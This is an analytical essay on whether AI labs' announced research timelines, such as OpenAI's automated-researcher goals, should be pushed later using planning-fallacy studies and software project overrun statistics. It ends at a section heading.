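# What software project overruns imply about AI labs' stated timelines

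## The argument from late software projects

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes publicly state a date or period in which they expect to reach a research milestone. Governments and investors may plan around these stated timelines. Software developers have announced dates for decades, and large software projects often finish late, so it is reasonable to ask whether AI milestones will also arrive later than their developers expect, and by how much.

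In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave dates for two internal goals. It aimed to have an automated AI research intern, a system that would meaningfully speed up the work of its human researchers, by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the second system as able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." The company still planned its work around the dates.

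OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that, by its own measurements, the company had met the intern goal, and repeated March 2028 as the date for the researcher. Someone who accepts the argument from late software projects treats the March 2028 date as informative but biased, and moves it later by the amount comparable projects have usually overrun. They neither ignore the date nor take it at face value on the ground that OpenAI knows its own research better than anyone else does.

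The argument has no known published source, and neither does the version that cites two notoriously late video games, *Duke Nukem Forever* and *Spore*, as a warning about AI timelines. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the related question of whether people should adjust their views about AI to correct for patterns in earlier predictions, such as repeated over-hype. That question concerns forecasts about a whole field, whereas a lab's date, such as March 2028, is closer to a project estimate because the people who give it also do the work.

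### The basic terms

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, introduced the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have run late. For example, a man who has needed three weekends to paint each previous room might set aside only one for the next. Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers make this mistake despite long experience of missed schedules. Wishful thinking cannot fully explain it, they argued, because people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for doing so.

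Buehler et al. (1994) stressed that planners believe both that most similar projects ran late and that their own will go to plan. Their example was the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. Its builders predicted that it would cost £4.9 billion and that the first trains would run in June 1993. By the time the paper appeared, the expected opening had slipped to May 1994 and the expected cost had risen to at least £10 billion.

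An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the project at hand, while an outside view is based on how similar projects turned out. A cook takes the inside view when he adds up the time for each step in a recipe and promises dinner at seven, while a guest who expects it no earlier than eight, because dinner at this house has never started before then, is taking the outside view.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls how he stumbled on the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied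 that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Fox also ranked this team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm for the book.

Fox knew the relevant history when he wrote his estimate, yet it was as hopeful as everyone else's. Knowing that projects run late does not by itself correct a forecast, so AI researchers' awareness that software is often late is weak evidence that their own timelines account for it. Kahneman draws a limited lesson from the episode, calling the close match between Fox's historical figures and the outcome a fluke and saying that the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds.

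One such reason is arithmetical. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, a building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each disruption is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent hazards, each with a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that something goes wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Planners who sense this often add time for delays, but rarely enough, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original.

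A reference class is the set of past projects that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. For a Friday evening drive to the airport, it might be earlier Friday evening drives there. An overrun ratio is the actual time (or cost) divided by the estimated time (or cost), so a project that is on target has a ratio of 1.0. The Israeli textbook took eight years against a typical guess of two, which is a ratio of 4.0. The Channel Tunnel's expected cost gives a ratio of a little over 2.0.

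The ratio for time also depends on the start date used, because an eleven-month slip is a proportionally larger overrun on a one-year project than on a ten-year one. OpenAI allowed itself 29 months for the automated researcher, counting from the livestream, so a ratio of 2.0 would mean the system arrives in August 2030.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting means correcting an estimate by the distribution of past errors in its reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the method three steps:

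1. Choose the class. It should contain enough past projects for the statistics to mean something, and the projects should be similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of errors. Using credible records, work out how often projects in the class overran, and by how much.
3. Adjust the estimate. Place the new project in that distribution and read off the most likely outcome.

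The forecaster never tries to guess what will go wrong. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, after the Treasury concluded that people who appraise public projects are systematically too optimistic. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads, or overrun ratios of about 1.45, 1.34 and 1.20. A forecaster would raise a £100 million estimate to £145 million if the project were classed as rail and to £120 million if it were classed as roads, so the choice of category in the first step strongly affects the forecast.

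A correction of this kind works only if past errors tend to be in the same direction. If poor data alone had caused the errors in the transport forecasts, they would have scattered around zero and shrunk as methods improved. Flyvbjerg found that the average error was well away from zero and that cost forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years.

The original procedure of Kahneman and Tversky had five steps, because it kept a place for what the forecaster knows about the particular case. After choosing a class and finding its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average:

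corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The corrected estimate equals the expert's estimate when ρ is 1 and the class average when ρ is 0. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

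The same formula can be applied to lateness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software projects have an average overrun ratio of 2.0 and that a close observer of one lab expects 1.2. If forecasts like the observer's have a ρ of 0.3, the corrected ratio is 2.0 + 0.3 × (1.2 − 2.0), or 1.76. Adjusting a lab's date only by the average overrun means setting ρ to zero, which treats everything known about the lab as uninformative. A reason to do so is that planners who believe their own plans all predict a ratio of 1.0, and a prediction that never varies cannot distinguish punctual projects from late ones. Information about a particular lab would have to come from another source, such as how its earlier dates turned out.

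The result should also be a range. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure contains the true value, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25 per cent of the time. They recommend starting from the range for the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.4 the range narrows by only 8 per cent, so modest knowledge of a project makes the forecast of its finish date only slightly more precise.

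Governments use this method, but how well it works is still unsettled. In 1977 its inventors wrote that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically. Flyvbjerg cites later experiments in support, including one in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84 per cent of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings 20 per cent lower. They were still overconfident, though, and predicting one's own grades is very different from forecasting a research programme with no finished precedent.

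### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises. After each stands what would defeat it.

1. People underestimate how long their own projects will take. This would fail if experienced planners with good reasons to be accurate gave dates that were right on average.
2. Records of past software projects show how large the error usually is. This would fail if the records varied so widely, or left out so many abandoned projects, that no one could draw a usable figure from them.
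3. AI labs' dates are estimates of the same kind. This would fail if labs announced dates as targets or as publicity, and privately expected something else.
4. AI research resembles software production in what causes delay. This would fail if AI milestones depended mainly on things with little counterpart in ordinary software, such as an unsolved scientific problem.
5. No other class of past projects fits better. This would fail if some other record, perhaps that of the labs' own earlier dates, matched more closely and held enough cases.

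Therefore, outsiders should move labs' dates later by the usual software error.

The argument concludes that AI labs will miss their stated dates, and that the delay will match the usual error in software estimates. If people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take, and labs' dates are sincere estimates, there is some reason to expect delay. Deciding whether to add three months or three years also requires usable records of software overruns, and software has to be the right comparison.

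It is hard to tell from the wording whether the dates are sincere estimates. On the livestream, OpenAI called March 2028 a goal, and Altman called reaching it "plausible", which could mean a fairly wide range of probabilities. The milestone has also shifted slightly. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its staff, which is a weaker milestone than a fully automated researcher. An overrun ratio is meaningful only if the completion criterion, the test for whether a milestone has been reached, stays the same from promise to delivery.

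Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, which is giving an estimate one does not believe to win money, staff or approval. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), an essay on infrastructure, better forecasting methods help a great deal when managers want accurate estimates, but other managers see optimistic figures as necessary to get projects started. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, notes that the livestream took place on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that lets it raise far more capital. The timing is evidence that OpenAI had an incentive to give an optimistic timeline, but it does not show that OpenAI misrepresented its estimate.

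Records of past software overruns include the effects of both salesmanship and honest error, so an outsider can use them to correct an AI lab's stated timeline without separating the two, provided that the lab faces similar pressures. If AI labs have more to gain from announcing an early date than ordinary software teams had, the correction will be too small. A lab that feared embarrassment might instead announce a later date than it expected to need, and the correction would then move the estimate in the wrong direction.

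The most natural objection from inside a lab is that nobody has ever built anything like an automated researcher, so no reference class exists. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives some reason to distrust this objection. It reports that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that close involvement in a project makes this worse. But some problems really are nearly unique. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Building an automated AI researcher looks more like that than like writing a school textbook. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

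Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution, which is to forecast the percentage overrun. Development projects in different technologies may be comparable on this measure even if their absolute costs have nothing in common, because an overrun depends largely on how realistic the planners were. A video game and an AI system can therefore belong to the same class. However, the comparison covers only the planners' realism, and leaves open whether the thing can be built. The 40 per cent of curriculum teams that gave up have no overrun ratio. Statisticians call this kind of gap censoring, and a forecaster who averages only the finished projects will predict a later date without allowing for the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

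## Why people underestimate how long their own work will take

Kahneman's textbook team had little reason to exaggerate, since its members wrote down their estimates privately, as an exercise, yet the estimates were still years too early. Kahneman explains that they extrapolated from the two chapters they had already written, and that the more cautious of them probably added a few months as a margin. But those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team had written them when it was most committed. Divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies then delayed the work, in a sequence nobody could have foreseen.

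Kahneman and Tversky also cited a 1970 study by Kidd, in which engineers underestimated how long repairs at power stations would take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found little other research on the question, so they ran five studies with university students, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

### What the experiments found

In one study, researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days. Their estimates averaged 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The theses took 55.5 days on average. Only 29.7 per cent of the students finished by their best estimate, and 48.7 per cent by their worst-case date. A planner's worst-case date may therefore have only about an even chance of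 being met.

The next three studies covered shorter tasks:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun ratio | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 29.7% |
| Academic work due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37.1% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 42.5% |
| School project, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 43.6% |
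| One-hour computer tutorial, no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29.3% |

These ratios are probably too low where some students never finished. The thesis average, for example, leaves out four students who had still not submitted two semesters after the survey.

The students believed their predictions. On average, they were 74 per cent sure they would finish their academic work on time, but they did so in only 37 per cent of cases. Their predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates for their theses tended to finish later (correlation 0.77). If the same is true of labs' dates, correcting them is better than ignoring them.

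When students finished their work depended more on outside deadlines than on their own plans. For academic work with a deadline, the deadline was 12.9 days away on average, and students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 81 per cent met the deadline, but only 39 per cent met their own prediction. The honours thesis had no outside deadline, and an AI lab's research milestone usually has none either.

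Other researchers have since found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to the literature review in *Backward planning*, a paper on making such predictions more realistic. But in their own systematic review, reported in *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) found that people overestimated about as often as they underestimated across all the tasks examined. Predictions for short laboratory tasks, which leave little room for surprises, were often unbiased. People tend to predict too long a time when an optimistic answer has unpleasant consequences, such as angry customers waiting for food. Software projects of at least 100 working hours did run over, by a median of about 20 per cent.

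The first premise therefore holds for large projects, but the typical error may be much smaller than the students' results suggest. The error also depends on the consequences of a wrong estimate for the person who makes it. People sometimes underestimate despite a penalty, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example suggests that a strong enough penalty can make them overestimate instead.

### Why experience does not correct the error

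In the school-project study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made their predictions. About 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for finishing the work, 7 per cent were about past projects, and 3 per cent were about what might go wrong. When asked about earlier delays, the students attributed their own to more temporary and specific causes than their friends' delays. A student who blames a late essay on a broken printer has no reason to allow more time for the next one. A lab that blames a missed date on a shortage of chips could reason the same way.

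The tutorial study tested whether reminders of past work help. Some students described how early or late they usually finished similar assignments and were told to keep this in mind. They still predicted an average of 5.3 days and took 6.3. Others also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe a plausible way this could happen. Their predictions and actual times both averaged 7.0 days.

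The reminder removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. Students who received it were off by an average of 1.9 days, early or late, compared with 1.8 for students who did not. Some had become too pessimistic, which balanced out those who were still too optimistic. Correcting labs' dates for lateness may likewise make them right on average but leave each one about as far off as before.

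To learn from experience, people also need to know how fast they worked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the AI evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current ones are far better. But a lab whose plans assume that AI will speed up its research needs to measure the effect, because its staff may be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

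Outsiders make a different mistake, which is to overestimate how long the work will take. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about people who had taken the tutorial, including each person's own prediction, and asked when that person would finish. The work took 6.8 days on average. The people doing it had predicted 5.5 days, which was 1.3 too few, and the observers predicted 8.5, which was 1.7 too many. Counting errors in either direction, the observers were off by an average of 2.7 days and the people doing the work by 1.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

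The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider and says such people are often much more accurate than the planners. The observers in this study were no more accurate, but they were students judging strangers and had no special experience with such tasks. Many of them relied on the other person's history, which was a poor guide because the participants finished this assignment much earlier than they said they usually did. An outsider who relies on past software delays could make the same mistake if AI research now moves faster than those projects did.

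### Other reasons why projects finish late

A project can miss its date because of strategic misrepresentation, even if nobody was sincerely overoptimistic. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen in large construction schemes, but they doubted that a wish to look good explained their own results. In the study of everyday tasks, students who were told that the accuracy of their predictions would be checked were just as optimistic as the rest. But in another experiment, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

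Selection can also make dates too early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of repainting kitchen cabinets. Someone who realises how much sanding and priming it involves may not start, while someone who expects an easy job goes ahead and overruns. Optimistic estimates are therefore overrepresented among finished projects. Something similar happens when a client chooses the lowest bid or a journalist quotes the boldest forecast. Suppose five researchers predict that a milestone will take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years, and it takes 5. They were right on average, but if journalists quote only the 3-year forecast, the public sees an overrun ratio of 1.67.

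People who are very optimistic about present AI techniques may also be more likely to join the companies pursuing them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge University, suggests this in Barfield's (2025) article *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*. If he is right, a lab's staff could sincerely agree on an early date because those who expected a later one had chosen to work elsewhere.

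The remaining explanation is statistical. A task planned for two weeks can finish at most two weeks early, but it can finish a year late. Its possible durations are therefore skewed to the right, with a long tail of slow outcomes. Delays also leave more time for further delays. The Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, begun in 1883, took so long to build that a civil war and two world wars interrupted the work.

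Because of this skew, adding up the most likely time for each task gives too low a total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step in a project has a 60 per cent chance of taking two weeks, a 30 per cent chance of taking three and a 10 per cent chance of taking eight. Two weeks is the most likely time, and a planner who predicts it will usually be right. But the expected time, the average over many such steps, is longer:

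0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.9 weeks

For ten steps done one after another, the most likely times add up to 20 weeks, but the expected total is 29 weeks, an overrun ratio of 1.45. The project takes 20 weeks only if every step takes two weeks. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an information technology project in which 215 of 443 tasks took less time than predicted and 196 took more. Yet the whole project took 3,130 working hours, 15 per cent more than the predicted 2,723. So even if a team estimates individual tasks well, its date for the whole project may not be realistic.

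### What each explanation predicts about an AI lab

The explanations have different implications for what a lab believes privately, whether outsiders can do better, and whether missed dates lead to better ones:

| Explanation | Do private and public dates agree? | Do outsiders do better? | Does feedback cure the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimism | Yes, and both are too early | They are less likely to be too early, but may be too late | Seldom, because people explain past delays away |
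| Strategic misrepresentation | No, the private date is later | They can improve on the public date, but probably not on the private one | Only if missing a date becomes costly |
| Selection of the boldest forecast | Yes for the person quoted, but other forecasters expect a later date | Yes, if they average many forecasts | No, because the boldest forecast still gets the attention |
| Skewed task times | Yes | Yes, if they use records of whole projects | Yes, if planners learn to add expected times |

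A lab's internal schedule would be the best evidence of whether its private and public dates agree, but outsiders rarely see one and have to look at other evidence, such as spending. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a robust signal that the industry believes in near-term progress, though they note that markets can be irrational. Heavy spending on computers makes it less likely that a lab is deliberately misstating its timeline, but people who were sincerely overoptimistic would spend heavily too.

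It is also unclear whether outsiders forecast AI better. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Those predictions were mostly informal and concerned the whole field, so they are weak evidence about how well a lab can schedule its own next project. The finding does suggest that technical knowledge alone does not make someone good at forecasting AI progress.

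Setting dates as a group could add to sincere optimism. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that people who estimated times in a group tended to think more positively, for instance about their team-mates' ability. According to a British Psychological Society summary, the researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them without a group discussion. Kahneman collected his team's estimates separately and they were still far too early, so this is at best a partial remedy.

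The wording of the question also affects the estimate. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work would require and others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. Those who started from a fixed number of hours gave much lower estimates for the same work. A lab that picks a year and then asks what it could achieve by then may be too optimistic for the same reason.

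### Labs' incentives in naming dates

Labs have clear reasons to name early dates. Many of their public forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent. In Barfield's article, Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between labs. But a lab that really expected to succeed soon would also try to raise money quickly.

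An early date may also be meant as a warning. Someone who wants governments to prepare might name the earliest plausible date, because preparing too late could be much worse than preparing too early. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". That date is the early end of a range, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by an overrun ratio as if it were a best estimate. Kersting suspects that warnings are partly self-serving, since a company that calls its technology dangerous can present itself as the only one fit to control it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the possibility of AGI deserves serious planning even if the companies' dates prove much too early.

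Managers can also use an early date to speed up the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software teams were more productive when clients negotiated their time estimates down by up to 20 per cent than when the teams kept their original estimates. Productivity tended to fall when the cuts were larger. In another experiment, programmers made more errors when researchers set the predicted time 40 per cent below what their previous work suggested. A lab might therefore choose a target somewhat earlier than the date it expects, without meaning to mislead anyone. Missing such a target would not show that the lab's forecasters were biased.

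People concerned about their credibility tend to give later dates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that paid project leaders a bonus for accurate predictions. The leaders began giving estimates they were almost certain not to exceed, and used the spare time for extra testing, training and documentation. Accuracy improved greatly, but productivity fell, and the company soon dropped the bonus. A lab that expected to lose customers or investors over a missed date would have a similar reason to add a margin.

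A lab that is raising money probably has more incentive to announce an early date than a late one. Investors and recruits respond when the lab announces the date, while any damage from missing it comes years later, and the lab may have redefined the milestone by then. This could be different for a lab that already has enough money and depends on customers who plan around its promises.

Labs also have a reason to give a single date when a range would be more honest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that people often see forecasters who give wide ranges as less competent, and sometimes trust a precise prediction more than a range that is more likely to be right. A lab may name a particular month because audiences find precision convincing, so the precision is weak evidence that the lab has a detailed schedule.

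## How late software projects run

Adjusting a lab's stated date for the usual software overrun requires knowing how large that overrun is. Published records disagree on the figure, and many measure cost or effort (the hours of work a project takes) rather than calendar time.

### What surveys found

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. Between 60 and 80 per cent of projects ran over budget or over schedule. The average overrun in cost or effort was about 30 to 40 per cent, which puts the actual figure at 1.3 to 1.4 times the estimate.

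Delays seem to have been smaller. Only one of the ten surveys quantified them, a 1984 study of 72 American projects. The average delay was 22 per cent, or a little over two months on a ten-month plan. In the same study, 65 per cent of projects finished late and 4 per cent early.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, list several other studies that measured time:

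| Projects studied | Average overrun ratio for time |
|---|---|
| 32 business applications in 5 organisations (1983) | 1.22 |
| 72 systems in 23 organisations (1984) | 1.22 |
| 42 software projects (2005) | 1.10 with flexible methods, 1.15 with sequential ones |
| 106 projects at one company, Landmark Graphics (2006) | 2.0 |
| 89 in-house applications at 89 firms (2009) | 1.23 |

Four of these studies suggest adding 10 to 25 per cent to a schedule, while the Landmark study suggests doubling it.

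None of the ten surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed used a random sample, and known response rates ranged from 22.5 to 51.4 per cent. Managers may also have under-reported their own overruns. The evidence on project size is mixed. In a Dutch survey, 28 per cent of all projects overran by at least 10 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of those that took more than 200 person-months. The 1984 study found overruns equally likely at every size, but its average project cost only $103,000.

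*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) also puts the average cost and effort overrun at about 30 per cent, with little change since the 1980s. Jørgensen blames much of the overrun on clients who choose the cheapest bid, and reports no tendency to underestimate in less competitive settings, such as in-house development. An AI lab planning its own research is in a similar position, which weakens the case for a correction. But the 89 projects in the last row of the table were also in-house, and they took on average 16 per cent more effort and 23 per cent more time than planned.

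### The Standish Group's 189 per cent

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy, which reported in 1994 that the average cost overrun was 189 per cent, a ratio of 2.89. A forecaster who used this ratio would add about six times as much to an estimate as one who used 1.3.

In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken give several reasons to doubt Standish's figure of 189 per cent. Standish described it in three incompatible ways. The first was the average overrun of "challenged" projects, which were finished but missed their budget, schedule or specification. The second also included cancelled projects. The third was the cost of projects as a percentage of their estimates, which would mean an overrun of only 89 per cent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of overruns, they got a figure close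 to 89 per cent.

Even that figure is far above the 33 or 34 per cent in comparable surveys. The sample may explain part of the gap, because Standish asked executives "to share failure stories". Its questionnaire also seems to have lacked a category for projects that came in under budget. Leaving out successful projects explains little of the gap, since they made up only 16 per cent of the total.

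Standish refused to explain its methods, so outsiders cannot show the number is wrong. Its later surveys reported average overruns of 142, 69, 45 and 43 per cent for 1996, 1998, 2000 and 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that the industry improved so quickly and suspect that Standish's samples became more representative.

The high figure has affected how projects are judged. One project cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report on its performance said this was not that bad because the industry average was supposedly worse.

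### Twice as long at Landmark Graphics

*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) covers projects at Landmark Graphics, the company where Little worked. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the 106 projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took nearly eight times as long.

Little found that the ratios roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A project is then as likely to have more than double the median ratio as less than half of it. If the median were 1.6, for example, ratios above 3.2 would be as common as ratios below 0.8. The high ratios are further from the median than the low ones, so the average is higher than the median.

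The Landmark data also give reason to doubt that a revised date deserves more trust than the original. Software managers often assume that estimates improve steadily as a project advances, and illustrate this with a narrowing "cone of uncertainty". According to *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter on the history of the idea, the engineer Barry Boehm published the diagram in 1981 with a footnote saying he had set the ranges subjectively. Later writers cited it as an empirical result, but Little found that the range of uncertainty at Landmark stayed nearly the same throughout a project.

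Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project*, a blog post, examines a larger set of Landmark data, with 882 estimates for 121 completed projects. The largest underestimates do shrink as the work proceeds, but for an arithmetical reason. No team can sensibly estimate a total that is less than the work it has already done, so

actual ÷ estimate ≤ 1 ÷ (share of the project completed)

Halfway through a project, the ratio of actual to estimated duration cannot exceed 2.0, and at 80 per cent it cannot exceed 1.25. Late estimates therefore have to look better than early ones, even if the team has learned nothing about its own speed.

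Suppose a project will take 20 months but the team initially expects it to take 10, so the overrun ratio is 2.0. After 10 months, the team predicts it needs another five, for a total of 15. The ratio for the whole project has fallen to 1.33, but the remaining work will take 10 months, twice what the team now expects, so its forecast of the work ahead is no better than before. When a developer announces a revised date, it may be safer to apply the overrun ratio to the estimated remaining time than to assume that the revision has removed the error.

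Re-estimation also makes it easier for a manager to claim that a project was on time, by comparing the finish date with the latest schedule instead of the first. Shape of Code notes that managers also have a reason to put off revising a schedule, because news of a delay makes them look bad.

### Why the typical project can be on budget while the average is far over

Flyvbjerg and colleagues assembled by far the largest of these data sets, covering 5,392 information technology (IT) projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They obtained the data on about half of the projects from companies and the rest from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. They could compare actual with estimated cost for 4,677 projects. The mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, but the median was 1.0, so about half of these projects cost no more than estimated.

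A few very large overruns can pull the mean well above the median. If nine projects finish exactly on budget and a tenth costs nine times its estimate, the median is 1.0 and the mean is (9 × 1 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.8. The worst overrun in the real data was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Its ratio of cost to budget, about 280, added 0.06 to the mean of the whole sample.

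Older data show the same skew. For the 72 projects in the 1984 study, Moløkken and Jørgensen give a median cost overrun of 34 per cent, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues give a mean of 66.7 per cent. A median is the better measure of how late a typical project runs, but someone who must pay for many projects needs the mean.

A median of 1.0 still seems to conflict with surveys in which most projects overran. The choice of companies may be part of the reason. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used only firms that formally tracked their projects, and only 29 of the 367 they approached agreed to take part. They suspect that such firms manage projects better than most. The estimates were also budgets negotiated within each organisation, and some included a margin of up to 15 per cent.

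### How the tail behaves

Above a ratio of 2.0, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that cost overruns follow a power law. The frequency of a final ratio x falls in proportion to x^−2.3. For a project that ends above 2.0, the chance of ending above some higher ratio x is therefore

(x ÷ 2)^−1.3

This gives a 41 per cent chance of passing 4.0 and a 5 per cent chance of passing 20. The distribution has a fat tail, so extreme outcomes are much more common than under a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution also has a long right tail, but it fitted the cost data less well.

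The paper puts 26.5 per cent of observations, or 495 projects, in this tail. But 495 is only 10.6 per cent of 4,677. It would be 26.5 per cent of about 1,870 projects, which may be the number that went over budget, although the paper does not say so. The smaller share fits the other results better. Under the power law, projects in the tail have a mean ratio of about 8.7. If they make up 10.6 per cent of the sample and the rest average about 1.0, the overall mean is

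0.106 × 8.7 + 0.894 × 1.0 ≈ 1.8

which matches the reported figure. With 26.5 per cent in the tail, the mean would be about 3.0. So roughly one project in ten had more than doubled its budget, and those projects account for about half of the mean.

The power law also gives a forecast for a project that is already in trouble. Suppose it has spent x times its budget, where x is at least 2, and is still unfinished. If it is eventually completed, the chance that its final cost ratio exceeds k times x is k^−1.3. Setting this chance to one half gives the median outcome:

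k = 2^(1/1.3) ≈ 1.7

The mean outcome is higher:

x × 1.3 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 4.3x

Projects that have already spent twice their budget have a median final cost of about 3.4 times the budget and a mean of about 8.7 times. For projects that have spent five times their budget, the median is about 8.5 times and the mean about 22 times. The further a project has overrun, the more additional overspending a forecaster should expect, contrary to the common intuition that a project so far over budget must be nearly finished.

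The median is much more reliable than the mean here. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the exponent averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Raising the exponent from one standard deviation below that average (2.15) to one above (2.55) lowers the median only from about 1.8x to 1.6x, but lowers the mean from 7.7x to 2.8x.

They go further and argue that IT projects have no true average cost overrun. Any finite sample has an average, but if the exponent is below 2, that average tends to keep growing as the sample does. They found exponents below 2 only when they started the tail at ratios between 7.1 and 18.8, and the fit to the tail as a whole implies a finite average. Their result is good evidence that averages from small samples are unreliable, but weaker evidence that no true average exists.

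### Failures that spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that links between parts of a system produce the extreme overruns. If one component changes, those that depend on it may have to change too, and the extra work spreads. They compare this with a forest fire, in which the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many clusters of trees stand next to each other.

A simulation tested the idea on a project with 300 components that each cost one unit. About half the components had no links, most of the others had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component overran by up to about 280 times its cost. The same overrun spread to every component that depended on it, and then to the components that depended on those.

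The overrun depends heavily on how many links the failed component has. If an isolated component takes 280 units, the project's total rises from 300 units to 579, a ratio of 1.9. If the component with 75 links fails in the same way, it and the 75 components linked to it each take 280 units, and the ratio is at least 72.

The simulated overruns only partly matched the real ones. Their tail exponent was 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data, but their tail began at a ratio of 28.7 rather than 2.0. The researchers also assumed that an overrun passes at full strength from one component to the next, and they did not check whether the real projects with the most links had the worst overruns. The simulation shows that linked failures can produce a fat tail, but it does not establish that they caused the one in the real data.

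### Schedules have a thinner tail than costs

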